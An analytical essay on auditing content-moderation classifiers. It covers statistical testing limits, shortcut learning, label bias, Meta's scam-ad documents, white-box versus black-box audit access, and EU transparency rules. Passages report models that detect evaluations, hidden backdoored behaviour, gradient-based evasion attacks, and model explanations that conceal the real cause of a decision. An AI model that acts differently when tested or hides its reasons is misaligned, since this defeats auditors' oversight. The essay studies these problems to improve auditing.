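If a classifier makes no errors on n randomly sampled posts, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 tests without an error, the bound is 0.1%, so a service with 10 million posts a day could make anywhere from zero to 10,000 errors daily. A single error in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

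More testing lowers the bound, but slowly. To bring it down to ten errors a day, the auditor would need 3 million tests with no errors. At 30 seconds each, the tests would take 25,000 hours, or about a year of work for 12 people. Even if reviewers very rarely made mistakes, those mistakes would also far outnumber the classifier's errors at such a low error rate.

The bound holds only for independent tests drawn from the real stream of posts. Three thousand sentences built from 100 templates are closer to 100 tests, for which the bound is 3%. That figure applies only to sentences built from those templates, not to what users write.

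Errors can also cluster. Suppose one post in 5,000 is in a particular dialect and the classifier wrongly removes all of them, which makes 2,000 wrong removals a day. A random sample of 3,000 posts has a 55% chance of containing no post in that dialect. Testing thirty posts in the dialect would expose the problem, but only if the auditor thought to do it. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that black-box auditors have far too many possible inputs to try, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss the failures that typical test sets miss.

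A rare failure may not stay rare. A spammer who discovers one wording that gets through will send it a million times, and last week's error rate is then a poor guide to this week's. In the worst case, more testing doesn't help. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no practical number of queries will reveal.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

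Suppose a group of trolls spends a week sending threats that all end with the same hashtag. The service tests two classifiers on 1,000 posts from that week. Classifier A has learned to recognise threatening language, and classifier B the hashtag.

| Kind of post | Number in the test set | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat with the hashtag | 100 | Flags it | Flags it |
| Threat without the hashtag | 0 | Flags it | Leaves it up |
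| Harmless post with the hashtag | 0 | Leaves it up | Flags it |
| Harmless post without the hashtag | 900 | Leaves it up | Leaves it up |

Both classifiers get every post right. The next month the trolls drop the hashtag, and people who condemn the campaign start using it. Classifier B now misses all the threats and removes the condemnations. Testing one post for each of the two middle rows would have exposed the difference beforehand. Even a million more posts from the first week would not have, because those rows would have stayed empty.

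In general, let $D$ be the set of posts on which two classifiers $f$ and $g$ disagree, and let $Q(D)$ be the share of a new stream of posts $Q$ that falls in this set. Their error rates on the new stream can differ by up to that share:

$$\big|\text{err}_Q(f)-\text{err}_Q(g)\big|\le Q(D)$$

Testing on the old stream can show that such posts were rare there, but it gives no information about how common they will be in the new one.

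In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data, with nothing to determine which one comes out. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The lower average shows only that pixelated images are harder, but the wider spread is more worrying because a copy's accuracy on the ordinary test was little guide to its accuracy on pixelated images.

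Breiman found that equally accurate networks could give different pictures of the same data. D'Amour and colleagues later showed that equally accurate models can also behave differently when conditions change. The effect persisted in a larger image model that scored 86.2% on the ordinary test.

Language models with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how closely they follow gender stereotypes. Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person identified by occupation or to somebody else. The wording always determined the answer, but a model could also rely on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between how strongly a version associated each occupation with women and the real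 share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and it was almost unrelated to the version's accuracy.

Retraining the same model on the same data can produce a version that behaves differently. Developers can benefit from this by training several versions and keeping the one that relies least on stereotypes, without giving up accuracy. It makes auditing harder, however, because a test result applies to the copy that was tested and may not hold after a service retrains its model.

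#### Clever Hans

Researchers call a classifier that succeeds through an irrelevant clue a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

The best-known example in machine learning comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. An older type of classifier recognised horses with an average precision of 80.45%, and a neural network with 81.60%, so judged by score they seemed about equally good. But about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small source tag in the corner, and the older classifier relied heavily on it. When the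 researchers added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, that classifier classified the car as a horse.

The researchers first noticed the tag by tracing which pixels raised each score, which requires access to the model's internals. They then confirmed their suspicion by editing pictures, which does not require that access. The neural network relied on a different irrelevant cue, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that software had added to make the pictures square. The researchers missed this when they checked individual results by hand.

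Those classifiers are old, but Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found the same weakness in general-purpose models that developers build many narrower ones on. They recreated the early months of the pandemic, when Covid X-rays were scarce, by combining 2,597 older X-rays from one American institution with 535 newer ones from a mixed public collection. A classifier built on a general medical image model had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over Covid and non-Covid images. It got every older X-ray right, but in the mixed collection it diagnosed Covid in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. The base model treated X-rays as similar because they had similar text printed on them.

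Sorting the errors by source exposed this problem, and an auditor can do that without opening the model. But the auditor has to know where each image came from, and the company may be the only one that knows. The reuse of base models is probably the part of the study most relevant to moderation, because Meta also builds narrower classifiers on general ones. A shortcut in the general model could then affect the detection of nudity, weapons and scams at once.

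Kauffmann and colleagues also tested software that looks for manufacturing defects in photographs, and it missed 4% of the defects. After the researchers switched to a better method of resizing the photographs, it missed 26%, because it had relied partly on fine detail that the new method smoothed away. A moderation service could have a similar problem if another team changed how the app compresses uploads, even if the classifier stayed the same.

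More testing reveals a shortcut only if the new tests separate the clue from what the classifier is supposed to detect, as the word swaps did for names of groups. To design such a test, someone has to suspect the clue first. A tester would have little reason to try a horse detector on pictures of cars with a source tag unless they already suspected that it relied on the tag.

### Labels with the same bias

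Test labels can contain the same bias as training labels. Suppose a test set includes 1,000 posts in a dialect that the service's reviewers do not speak. The reviewers correctly label the 50 posts that break the rules, but they also mistake 100 friendly insults for harassment. Classifier C, which learned from the same reviewers' labels, flags all 150 posts, while Classifier D flags only the 50 real violations.

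| | Measured precision | Measured recall | Actual precision | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier C** | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| **Classifier D** | 100% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The service would choose C because of its perfect score. With ten times as many posts and the same reviewers, it would make the same choice with more confidence. A shared bias differs in this way from ordinary labelling mistakes, which give a classifier no consistent pattern to learn. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that test data can reinforce the biases of a dataset.

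An auditor who used these labels to compare false positive rates between dialects would also find no sign of unfairness. C wrongly flags 100 of the 950 allowed posts in the dialect, a false positive rate of 10.5%, but the reviewers labeled those posts as violations, so the measured rate is zero.

This is a risk wherever the same workforce supplies both the training labels and the evaluation labels. At Meta, reviewers' decisions become new training examples, and reviewers also judge the samples behind the company's precision figures. The asthma case was similar because the patients in the test records had received the same extra care as those in the training records.

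One remedy is to have people who speak the dialect relabel the 150 flagged posts without seeing the earlier labels or the classifier's decisions, which would take them little more than an hour. Another is to write pairs of posts that mean the same thing in two dialects and check whether the classifier treats them alike. Someone still has to judge whether the two versions mean the same thing, which can be hard for jokes and insults, but no one has to decide whether a post breaks the rules.

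### Cause and intent

Suppose an auditor finds that a service removes 4% of harmless posts in one language and 1% in another. The training labels may have been worse in the first language, so harmless posts in it get higher scores. Or the scores may be equally good in both languages, but the company chose a lower removal threshold for the first. Or the written rules may ban a word that is a slur in one language and an everyday word in the other. The company would have to fix the labels in the first case, the threshold in the second and the rules in the third.

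More tests can sometimes narrow down the cause. If the auditor can see scores, and translated pairs of posts get equal scores but different decisions, the difference probably comes from the threshold. If the service returns only decisions, the auditor usually cannot tell whether the scores or the threshold caused the difference.

Published totals are even harder to interpret. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), from the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compares what eight social networks reported about their moderation in the EU in the second half of 2025. For every 100 items that users reported as illegal, Facebook took nine moderation actions and X took 64. Facebook may ignore valid reports, or its users may report more legal posts. At Snapchat, reports of child sexual exploitation and abuse fell from 50,000 a month to about 100. The Danish researchers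 attribute the drop to a change in how Snapchat files its figures, so it is not evidence that children's experiences changed.

Outputs are least informative about intent. Internal Meta documents on scam advertisements, described in Reuters articles collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, show how much an observer can miss about why a platform leaves something up. In a December 2024 document, Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. The company also projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue that year. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but did not provide it.

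According to the documents, the software often flagged the advertisers behind these ads as suspicious, but Meta banned them only if the software predicted with at least 95% certainty that they were committing fraud, and charged the other suspects more for their ads. Someone who saw one of these ads might have wrongly assumed that the software had failed to recognise it. Other scams stayed up because the written rules allowed them. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% violated the company's policies. A classifier that applied those policies perfectly would have left up about 112 of the 146.

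Money may also have played a part. In a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was told not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said the higher prices were meant to reduce scams by making suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests they had led to fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. He said the documents the reporters saw "present a selective view".

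Stone may be right about the motive, which a few leaked documents can't establish. But no one could have discovered the 95% threshold or the 0.15% figure by testing from outside. If the documents are correct, a more accurate classifier alone would not have solved the problem, because the threshold and the rules were also keeping scams online.

### When the tested system is not the deployed one

Even a well-designed test may examine the wrong system. A vendor's API may run a different version from the one a deployer uses, or lack filters that the deployer has added. The team that studied Twitch could not fully separate AutoMod from what seemed to be another filter behind it. Developers may also know what a black-box test contains. Casper and colleagues point out that they can then change a system's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Even engineers acting in good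 faith who fix every error in a public test set will raise the classifier's score on that set more than they improve its performance on other content.

The Meta documents describe a more deliberate effort to influence what regulators saw. In 2024, Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. It realised that Japanese regulators were using searches of the Ad Library, its public database of ads on its platforms, as a simple test of how well it dealt with scams. Reuters reported on December 31, 2025 that Meta then removed scam ads in general but also concentrated on those that the regulators' searches were likely to find. Staff wrote that the aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end of the effort, they had gone four days without finding any scam ads in such searches. A Japanese legislator remarked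 that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the requirement. Meta later used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

Stone replied that this was not misleading. When Meta deletes a scam ad from the library, he said, it also deletes the ad from its platforms, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

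He is right that the deleted ads were really gone, but the searches are still not a fair measure of the rest. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, the regulators see a fall of 100%, while the real fall is 5%. The searches had been a rough but useful sample until the clean-up, after which they mostly measured the clean-up itself. The drop in user reports is separate evidence and may reflect a real improvement, but people also stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. According to a 2023 estimate in the same documents, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports of scammers who had messaged them.

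Testing only in its own country can also mislead a regulator. After Taiwan forced Meta to verify advertisers, the company found in experiments that fraudulent ads fell there, but its software showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries. Someone testing from Taipei would have correctly seen an improvement but could not have seen that the ads had moved elsewhere.

The European Commission has since preliminarily found that Meta did not properly assess or reduce the risk from scam ads, likely violating the Digital Services Act, as Smalley (2026) reported in *European Commission* on December 3, 2026. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover.

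A language model may detect a test even when the company does not know about it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, up from 72% for its predecessor.

### Tests that a company cannot prepare for

One remedy is to run the test unannounced. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought ads on Facebook and Instagram that asked people whether they wanted a return of 10% a week, which is more than 14,000% a year. Meta's rules prohibit promotions for get-rich-quick schemes, but the ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's software also offered to write more enticing versions.

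Horwitz tested the system that real advertisers use, when nobody at Meta was expecting him. His test proves that such ads could get through, but a handful of ads cannot show how often they do. The type of account also mattered, since Meta's software had stopped ads from a different type in an earlier trial. Unannounced tests can also mislead bystanders. More than three dozen people enquired about the investment, including a man who was up all night looking for work, and Horwitz had to tell them that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

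Another remedy is to sample from production logs, the records that a service keeps of its real decisions. An auditor with the legal power to demand these logs can pick a date that has already passed and draw posts at random from that day, both removed and left up, so the company cannot prepare. The sample also reflects the service's actual thresholds, filters and users. The auditor still needs independent people to label the posts, or the labels will reflect the reviewers' biases.

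The auditor also has to trust that the logs are complete. An unannounced test can help check this. If the auditor secretly publishes 60 posts and all of them appear in the logs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of posts missing. This works only if the company can't recognise the auditor's posts and those posts are typical of the ones it might leave out.

Outsiders without such powers can ask users for their data. Volunteers could install a program that keeps a copy of everything they post and records what the service does with it. This would let researchers study removed posts, which are otherwise almost impossible to sample from outside. If 2,000 people each published 100 posts a month and the service removed 0.4% of them, as in the earlier example, researchers would have about 800 removals a month to judge. That is close to the 1,000 a company might use for its own precision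 estimate, but the sample would be less informative because many of the removals would come from the same few people.

Volunteers who donate their data are unlikely to be typical. People who have lost a post or an account have more reason to join, though researchers can reduce this bias by counting only what happens after someone joins. It is harder to correct for the absence of people who send threats, who have good reason not to take part. Donated data will therefore usually be better for finding over-moderation than under-moderation.

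Users can donate the ads they see instead of what they write. Taiwan has a website where citizens report fraudulent ads, and the government runs its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that investment scam ads had fallen by 96% over the past year, after stricter regulation. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29% in the places that required it. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and kinds of ads, but Taiwan would have had only Meta's figure if it hadn't made its own count.

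## What auditors learn from access beyond outputs

An auditor can ask a company for more than the chance to submit posts, such as the model's weights, the training data or the labellers' instructions. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, and Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that it is the necessary minimum. These claims are compatible, and the two papers differ mainly over what else an auditor should ask for.

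### What Casper and colleagues want to see

White-box access makes it easier to find inputs that cause a failure. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether tiny changes to a banned image would get it past a classifier. The weights let the auditor compute the gradient, which shows for every number in the image whether raising it would raise or lower the score. A simple attack then shifts every number in image $x$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score $s$:

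$$x' = x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x)\big)$$

An auditor with access to a classifier's gradients can find out in one calculation how sensitive its output is to each colour value in an image. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million colour values, so a black-box tester who altered them one at a time would need three million queries to learn this. Better black-box methods need far fewer, but Casper and colleagues regard many of them as inefficient ways of estimating the gradient.

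The advantage is smaller for text because a word can't be changed by a small amount, though researchers have found ways around this. Outsiders can also get some of the benefit without this access by developing an attack on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and trying it on a closed one. This worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2, two older commercial models.

Casper and colleagues also think that inspecting a model can provide evidence that a failure is absent, which querying it does poorly. Their example is a language model that might pander to users by echoing their politics. If no program could determine from the model's internal numbers whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for pandering. An auditor could look for traces of a dialect in a moderation classifier in the same way. But if a program can detect the dialect, which is likely in any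 model that handles language well, the auditor still doesn't know whether the dialect affects the classifier's decisions. If a program fails to detect the dialect, the program may be too crude to find it.

Outside-the-box access helps an auditor choose tests and trace failures to their source. An auditor who learns that all the labellers came from one country, for example, would know to try slang from elsewhere. The company's own test results show which problems it has already looked for. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training sets that found hateful and sexual material others had overlooked, some of it related to child abuse. Querying the finished models would hardly have revealed this material.

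Most of the experiments the paper reviews involve image classifiers or general language models, so it supports the general case for access beyond outputs better than it predicts what an auditor would find in a hate-speech classifier. To reduce the risk of leaks, the paper suggests that auditors could work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, or send in their analysis programs and get back only the results.

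### Why Cen and Alur start with queries

Cen and Alur compare four things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model. Only the trained model makes the decisions. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, as D'Amour and colleagues found with 50 image classifiers, so evidence from the data alone may not apply to the model in use. A black-box audit, like a car crash test, shows how the actual product behaves without requiring the manufacturer to hand over its designs.

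Queries also work on any kind of model. An auditor can send the same test posts to a decision tree and a neural network, or to a classifier before and after the vendor rebuilds it. Meta manipulated its Ad Library before regulators searched it, so Cen and Alur go too far when they say that query results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. Later in the paper, they list protection against such manipulation as future work.

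The two papers agree on a good deal. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of their paper, Cen and Alur list five of Casper and colleagues' objections to black-box audits and endorse broader access. Both papers would let auditors query the system, but accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions and are a poor guide to fixing a failure. However, Cen and Alur think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work at many companies can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues worry more that black-box audits will become the norm and give the public false confidence.

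### An audit as a hypothesis test

To decide how much evidence an audit needs, Cen and Alur treat it as a hypothesis test. Take the claim "this classifier wrongly removes no more than 2% of group A's posts", and let $q$ be the true share. They express any requirement as a function $g$ that is zero or less when classifier $f$ complies, which here gives

$$g(f)=q-0.02\le 0$$

The auditor sees only a sample of posts, so $q$ remains unknown. A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, which the auditor rejects only if the evidence against it is strong. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption because it determines who bears the burden of proof.

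Suppose first that the auditor presumes compliance. The auditor draws 1,000 of group A's posts at random, and independent reviewers find $X$ wrong removals among them. If $q$ is exactly 2%, the expected number is 20, but chance could easily make it 24. The auditor therefore sets a cut-off $c$ in advance and declares a violation only if $X$ reaches it. The chance of wrongly accusing a company whose rate is exactly 2% is

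$$P(X\ge c)=\sum_{k=c}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}\,0.02^k\,0.98^{1000-k}$$

The cut-off fixes this error rate and also the chance of missing a real violation:

| Cut-off | Accuses a classifier with a rate of 2% | Misses a rate of 3% | Misses a rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 15% | under 1% |
| 29 | 3% | 40% | 3% |
| 35 | 0.1% | 80% | 19% |

Auditors who follow the convention of accepting at most a 5% risk of a false accusation would choose a threshold of 29. They would then fail to detect a rate of 3%, which is 1.5 times what the company claims, 40% of the time. To reduce both risks at once, they would need a larger sample.

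If the auditor instead presumes non-compliance, the company has to prove its claim. With the same 1,000 posts and the same 5% limit, the company passes only if reviewers find 12 or fewer wrong removals. If they find between 13 and 28, the evidence is too weak to overturn either presumption, so the outcome depends on which one the auditor started with.

The presumption also affects how much data a company wants to share. If the auditor presumes compliance and gets only 100 posts, proving a violation takes six wrong removals, and a classifier with a true rate of 4% would go undetected 79% of the time. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, a company with a true rate of 1.5% would pass only about 27% of the time with 1,000 posts but 98% of the time with 10,000, so it has good reason to share more.

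Cen and Alur found that a New York City law on hiring software requires "statistically significant" bias audits without specifying whether auditors should presume compliance or noncompliance. An auditor who presumes compliance cannot get a statistically significant result that confirms it. For example, finding 20 wrong removals in a sample of 1,000 posts is consistent with a rate of 2%, but also with 2.5%.

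Repeated testing raises the risk of a false accusation. If the true rate were exactly 2% for each of 20 groups, an auditor who tested them all with a cut-off of 29 would have about a 50% chance of wrongly accusing the company at least once.

Auditors can run this test without the classifier's weights, but they need a random sample of real posts, a way to tell which ones come from group A, and reviewers who don't share the classifier's biases. The company usually has to supply the sample, so checking even a simple claim about error rates can require more than query access. If the claim fails, the test doesn't show why.

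### Explanations after the fact

The usual way to explain a single decision is to estimate which words mattered. SHAP, which Hartmann and colleagues used on commercial services, is one method. Another is LIME, which deletes different words from a post, records the score of each altered version, and fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f(z)-\beta_0-\sum_i\beta_i z_i\Big)^2$$

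Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is still in version $z$ and 0 if not, $f(z)$ is the classifier's score, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to versions close to the original. The words with the largest $\beta_i$ become the explanation.

LIME chooses the deletions at random, so a second run on the same post can highlight different words. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that this instability is well documented but that LIME remains popular, partly because it is fast. More deletions make the result steadier but require more queries. An auditor can run the method several times and disregard any word that isn't highlighted consistently.

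Even with access to a model's weights, auditors can get different explanations of its decisions depending on the method they use. Dhara and Sheth's *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP and a white-box method called Integrated Gradients to a toxicity classifier that was right 94% of the time. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank input, moves gradually towards the real text, and adds up how strongly the score responds to each word. SHAP tended to pick out a few explicit words, while Integrated Gradients spread the credit more widely. For one harmless comment that the classifier correctly passed, Integrated Gradients ranked "to" as the third most influential word, behind "away" and "war", which would be little help to a moderator. The study discusses only a handful of comments and doesn't establish which method was more accurate, but a company that could choose between them could report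 whichever explanation made its classifier look better.

### Reading a model's internals

More ambitious tools try to interpret activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a text. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks them into many "features", and other software labels each feature according to the texts that activate it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that these labels are independent of a feature's influence on the model's behaviour. A feature labelled "insults" might activate on insults without affecting whether a post is removed.

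Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools for interpreting activations help explain what language models do. In one case, Gemma, an open model from Google, misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables that had misleading names, it made the mistake only once in 30. They collected many such experiments and asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The predictor could read the original exchange and, in some trials, use one of three interpretation tools.

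None of the tools improved the predictions made by models from any of three leading companies. The tools' output usually included both the suspected cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output made the causal link explicit in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect.

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model and challenged others to find it. The tools may therefore be better at exposing something planted than at explaining ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues studied general language models, and a classifier with a single narrow task might be easier to interpret. They also let the predictor read the models' internals but not alter them. Still, an auditor who can submit an edited post can see the result without having to predict it.

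Inspection has been more useful for raising suspicions, as it was with the source tag on the horse pictures.

### Instructions and training records

Auditors may learn more from labelling instructions than from weights because, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, a conventional classifier never receives the written policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. An auditor reading the instructions could quickly spot a bad one, such as an instruction to flag any post that names a person and a weapon, but might not find it after months of studying the weights.

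An experiment with posts from the social network Bluesky suggests how much detailed instructions matter. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave language models either short definitions of each violation or the same definitions with detailed rules on what counts and what is exempt. Adding the rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged, although the models' weights stayed the same. It also raised their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, by up to 25%. That gain is uncertain because, by the researchers' own labels, only 27 of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts broke the rules, but the fall in flagging doesn't depend on those labels. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the team had to use those of Hive, which supplies Bluesky's automated labels.

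Training data can show an auditor which shortcuts a classifier may have learned. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read 5,000 training examples and propose superficial patterns, such as the word "never". Their software kept the patterns statistically associated with a particular label. It then edited each pattern out of some examples without changing the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's score fell.

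The researchers tried this on two language models trained on the same data to judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa on six. The researchers could find candidate patterns in the data, but they needed the models' outputs to see which ones each model used. That fits both sides of the 2024 debate. The method also works on toxic comments. Using the patterns it found, the researchers corrected a classifier about as well as an earlier method that needed people to label which groups each comment mentioned.

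Auditors can also find questions to ask in records of the training procedure. Cen and Alur report that around 2017, Facebook's system for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that attracted the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. Nobody could have been sure of that effect from the formula alone, but an auditor who saw the weighting could have asked the company to justify it.

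### Moderators that read the rules

Some newer moderation models take a written policy as input. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of such models that anyone can download. A developer supplies a policy and a post, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. OpenAI says developers can review the reasoning to understand how the model reaches its decisions.

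OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) is more cautious, warning that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. In a test with several policies at once, the larger model got every label right for 46.3% of inputs, slightly more than the company's much bigger GPT-5 Thinking. Conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better. These results are more than a year old and newer models may have surpassed them, but greater accuracy wouldn't show that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the labels.

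An auditor can test a stated reason by changing what it mentions. *Position* (2026) describes experiments that alter the factor presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose a model removes a post because it "threatens a named person". If the auditor takes out the threat and the model still removes the post, something else was enough to cause the removal. The auditor should also change things that the reason leaves out. If replacing "gay" with "straight" reverses the verdict, the stated reason omitted a factor that affected the decision.

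In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) changed the policy instead. They took conversations with AI systems that broke one rule on a list, deleted only that rule, and had the models judge again, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, gave that verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned at length first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built to apply written policies, gave it in only 36%. Some of the other verdicts may be defensible, if another rule on the list also covered the conversation. But reordering the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict, also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from about 82% to 74%. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing model of their own, so independent replication would be welcome.

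A moderation model's reasoning sometimes contradicts its verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that identify a harm in their reasoning and then answer "safe", or find nothing wrong and answer "unsafe". Its training method makes such conflicts less common. But like the method of Li and colleagues, it uses sample explanations from another model that had been given the correct verdict. Such examples teach a model what a good justification looks like, rather than how to report what led to its decision.

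Agreement between a model's stated reasons and its verdicts is weak evidence that the reasons produced the verdicts. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the Bluesky rules behind their decisions. The models cited similar rules when they agreed and rather different ones when they disagreed. This would happen if the models used the rules to decide, but also if they decided first and then picked rules that fitted. Each model left about half of the 177 rules uncited, though perhaps few of the posts in the sample had anything to do with those rules.

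More direct evidence shows that explanations can leave out the real cause. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which language models gave answers based on stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotyped feature. Karvonen and colleagues also found misleading reasoning in newer models, in cases where nobody had planted a clue. Training a model to give better reasons may not solve the problem. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide when to intervene, training raised the share of explanations that named the correct type of intervention from 38% to 47%. The paper warns against treating this as evidence that the explanations had become more faithful.

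A reason can justify a decision without having driven it, but an auditor can't use such a reason to predict how the model will classify future posts. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) draws the same conclusion about decisions in organisations generally, arguing that auditors must also measure a model's behaviour because it can give justifications that follow the policy while relying on quite different cues.

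Auditors can do that with edited posts and policies, without seeing the model's weights, but they need the exact policy text and model version that the service uses.

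## Published accuracy figures and mandatory audits

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, makes companies publish error rates that outsiders would otherwise have to estimate. Article 15(1)(e) requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, along with a description of the software's purpose and safeguards. Under Article 42(2)(c), platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by the EU's 24 official languages. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reporting duty has applied to all services since February 2024, though very small companies are largely exempt. The largest platforms report every six months.

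At first each company chose its own format for its reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these formats with a common template for data collected from July 1, 2025. The first reports in the new format came out in February 2026 and the second in August.

### What the template requires

Companies have to fill in accuracy, precision and recall as numbers between 0 and 1. The instructions require separate rows for each moderation system, such as a classifier, and all three measures "for automatically removed content".

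Nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone. A removed post is either a true positive or a false positive, but recall also depends on the false negatives, which are still online. If a company took the phrase literally and counted nothing except removals, the formulas would reduce to

$$\text{accuracy}=\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+0}=1$$

An imaginary service removes 40,000 posts, 38,000 of them correctly, and misses 12,000 violations. If it counted only the posts it removed, it would report 95% accuracy, 95% precision and 100% recall. Its true recall is 76%, but it would report the same figures if it had missed 12 million violations. It can estimate its true recall only by sampling the posts it left up.

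The annex doesn't specify how to sample posts, how many a company should check, who should judge them or whether to publish a margin of error. Companies must instead describe their method in a text field of up to 5,000 characters and, where possible, explain how the error rates vary between groups of people or types of product. They must also report how much prohibited content users see, for example as a share of all views. A company that measures this by sampling views already has much of what it needs to estimate recall.

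Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules also let companies choose how they measure accuracy. A company can have people re-judge a random sample of removals, or it can count every removal as correct unless someone successfully appealed it. The second method costs almost nothing, and the reported accuracy rises when the company grants fewer appeals. If the imaginary service reversed 160 of its 40,000 removals on appeal, it could report 99.6% accuracy even though 5% of the removals were wrong.

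The Meta team opposes requiring a single method, because a bad mandatory method would be worse than several methods that companies disclose. This is reasonable, but two figures in the same column of the template may then measure different things.

### What eight platforms filed

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The first three columns of numbers below come from those filings, and the last is calculated from them.

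| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of counted items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about three quarters |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | nearly all |
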